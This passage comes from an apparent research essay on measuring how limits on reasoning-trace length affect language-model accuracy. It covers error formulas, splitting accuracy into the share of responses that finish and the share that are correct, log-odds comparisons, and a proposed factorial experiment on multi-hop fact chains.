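where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Again there is no point at which the model stops reasoning. The formula closely matched the results of three models on most of eight tasks, in a total of about 200,000 prompts. On one task it failed until Raju and Netrapalli modified the problem. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves, so the match is only modest evidence about the cause of the errors. It does show that a steep fall has an ordinary explanation. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, similarly warns against passing over such explanations in favour of more exciting ones.

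A better approach is to find out what kind of mistake the model made. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and has it write each move and the resulting position. This shows whether the model chose the wrong move or chose correctly and lost track of the pieces. *LEAD* also tests single moves in isolation, giving the model only the current position. A model that gets single moves right but fails in a long solution can apply the method, so its trouble is probably with length.

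### Unfinished answers and wrong answers

Kaiser and colleagues offer a way to keep these causes apart even when a company hides its models' traces. It needs only three measurements: whether each response finished, whether it was correct, and how many tokens it used. The first two multiply to give accuracy:

accuracy = (share of responses that finish) × (share of finished responses that are correct)

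Dividing accuracy by the average number of tokens gives the number of correct answers per token, which can help show that two models with similar accuracy have different problems. On CogniLoad, o4-mini was right 76% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, but Gemini used more than twice as many tokens (14,416 on average, against 6,232). Gemini was usually correct when it finished, and it lost most of its points by running out of tokens. Many weaker models finished but gave wrong answers.

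More tokens would not always have helped the responses that hit the limit. Several models ended their traces with repeated phrases, so they may have been stuck in a loop. The small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B hit the limit on 85.9% of the logic puzzles in another set.

The second share in the formula can also mislead when a limit is tight. Suppose a model with no limit finishes 100 questions and gets all 60 easy ones right, but only 20 of the 40 hard ones. Its finished answers are 80% correct. With a tight limit, it finishes only the easy questions, so its finished answers are 100% correct. This percentage rises only because the limit removed the hard questions from the calculation. Researchers can avoid this by forcing an answer to every question or by comparing only questions that the model finished under both conditions.

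### The ceiling problem

Even a perfectly enforced limit leaves the question of how to compare two losses when the tasks start from different levels. Suppose that shortening the trace has these effects:

| | Pattern task | Composition task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a full trace | 98% | 80% |
| Accuracy with a short trace | 95% | 60% |
| Loss in percentage points | 3 | 20 |
| Loss in log-odds | 0.95 | 0.98 |
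| Increase in errors | 2.5 times | 2 times |

In percentage points, composition seems to suffer far more. But a task that starts at 98% has so few errors that even a large proportional increase looks small. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and 98% is odds of 49 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of this ratio:

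log-odds = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

In log-odds, accuracy on the pattern task falls from ln 49 = 3.89 to ln 19 = 2.94, and accuracy on the composition task falls from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 1.5 = 0.41. The two losses are almost equal on this scale. The pattern task has the larger relative increase in errors, because its error rate rises by a factor of 2.5, from 2% to 5%, while the composition task's error rate doubles from 20% to 40%.

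None of these scales is always right. Percentage points suit a user who cares about the number of wrong answers. Log-odds are better if a limit makes every question harder for the model by a similar amount. A claim that a limit hurts composition more is safest when it holds on both scales, and some of the existing evidence does. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues described earlier, a trace helped Qwen3-32B far more on explicit composition tasks than on knowledge tasks, and the gap remains large in log-odds, with gains of about 3.0 and 0.7.

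The best remedy is to choose questions so that the model is equally accurate on both tasks with a full trace. If both tasks start at 90% and one ends at 85% and the other at 60%, the second has lost more on any of these scales. Starting well below 100% also makes the result more precise. With 500 separate questions for each figure in the table, the difference between the two log-odds losses has a margin of error of about 0.8 either way, mostly because the model makes so few mistakes on the pattern task.

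### A factorial design

A factorial experiment varies several factors and tests every combination, which shows whether the effect of one depends on another. Here the main question is whether the effect of the token limit depends on how many operations have to happen in order.

The experiment would start with single facts that the model can recall immediately. Researchers would combine them into two kinds of question: chains, like the one about Tesla and radon, and sums, in which the model looks up the same number of facts separately and adds them. An extra fact makes the sequence of operations in a chain longer, but in a sum it mostly adds work that the model can do in parallel. Both kinds would use two, three or four facts, and their answers would be equally hard to guess.

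A third kind of question would be a two-hop chain with a familiar shortcut, like the one about the author of *Hamlet*. For some of the unfamiliar chains, researchers could invent the first fact and teach it to the model, so that no text connects the start with the answer. Every answer should be a single word or number, so that the token limit never cuts it off, and a program should confirm that every question has exactly one answer.

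Each question would then appear under five conditions:

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Shows whether the model can solve the question at all |
| Short trace, with the limit stated in the prompt | Measures the effect of planned brevity |
| The same limit, imposed without warning | Measures the extra cost of interruption |
| Immediate answer | Removes the written record and the extra passes |
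| Immediate answer after filler | Adds tokens, but no record |

The limit would be half of the model's usual trace length for that type of question, and the filler would be as long as the short trace. If the model scored better with the short trace than with filler, the difference would have to come from the trace's content. Six versions of the chains and sums plus one set of familiar chains, with 500 questions in each, would require 17,500 answers per model across the five conditions. As above, the compliance checks would cover trace length, refusals, unfinished responses, and whether the model used zero reasoning tokens when it had to answer immediately.

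The analysis can use a single equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + b × L + f × (L × F) + d × (L × H)

Each question has its own baseline. L is 1 under the limit and 0 with a full trace. F is the number of facts, and H is the number of lookups that depend on an earlier one, so H is 3 for a chain of four facts and 0 for any sum. The key term is the interaction, d, which measures how much more the limit hurts with each additional dependent lookup, after allowing for the number of facts. If d is clearly below zero, the limit does extra harm to composition. Researchers should also plot each chain length separately, because a model that fails suddenly at the third hop would not fit a straight line. They should choose the question types and the scale before seeing any results.

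### What each view predicts

The three views of composition predict different results, at least in their simplest forms:

| Result | Composition needs written steps | Models can compose without them | Traces reproduce familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar chains, immediate answer | Near chance | Above chance for short chains, then falling | Near chance |
| Unfamiliar chains, full trace | High | High | Low |
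| Familiar chains, immediate answer | High only where a shortcut exists | High | High |
| Interaction term d | Clearly negative from the second hop | Near zero for short chains, negative for longer ones | Near zero once questions are equally familiar |
| Filler on chains | No help | Some help with short chains | No help |
| Changing a written result, such as 86 to 85 | The answer changes | The answer may stay the same on short chains | The answer often stays the same |

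For the last row, researchers must edit the trace before the model answers. The row for unfamiliar chains with a full trace is the most important test of the pattern-matching view, because the other two views both predict success there. Those two views make different predictions about immediate answers to the same questions.

Other results would point to a fault in the method. If accuracy falls only when the limit comes without warning, interruption is the likely cause. If accuracy falls equally on chains and sums, the limit has made recall or arithmetic harder in general. If a few examples of immediate answers in the prompt restore most of the lost accuracy, the model could probably already compute the answers without written steps.

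The short trace also allows a more exact prediction, because a model may combine written and latent steps. If a model can do h hops before each result it writes, and has room to write j intermediate results, it should solve chains of up to h × (j + 1) hops. With room for one intermediate result, a model that can do one hop at a time should fail at three hops, while a model that can do two at a time should succeed at four.
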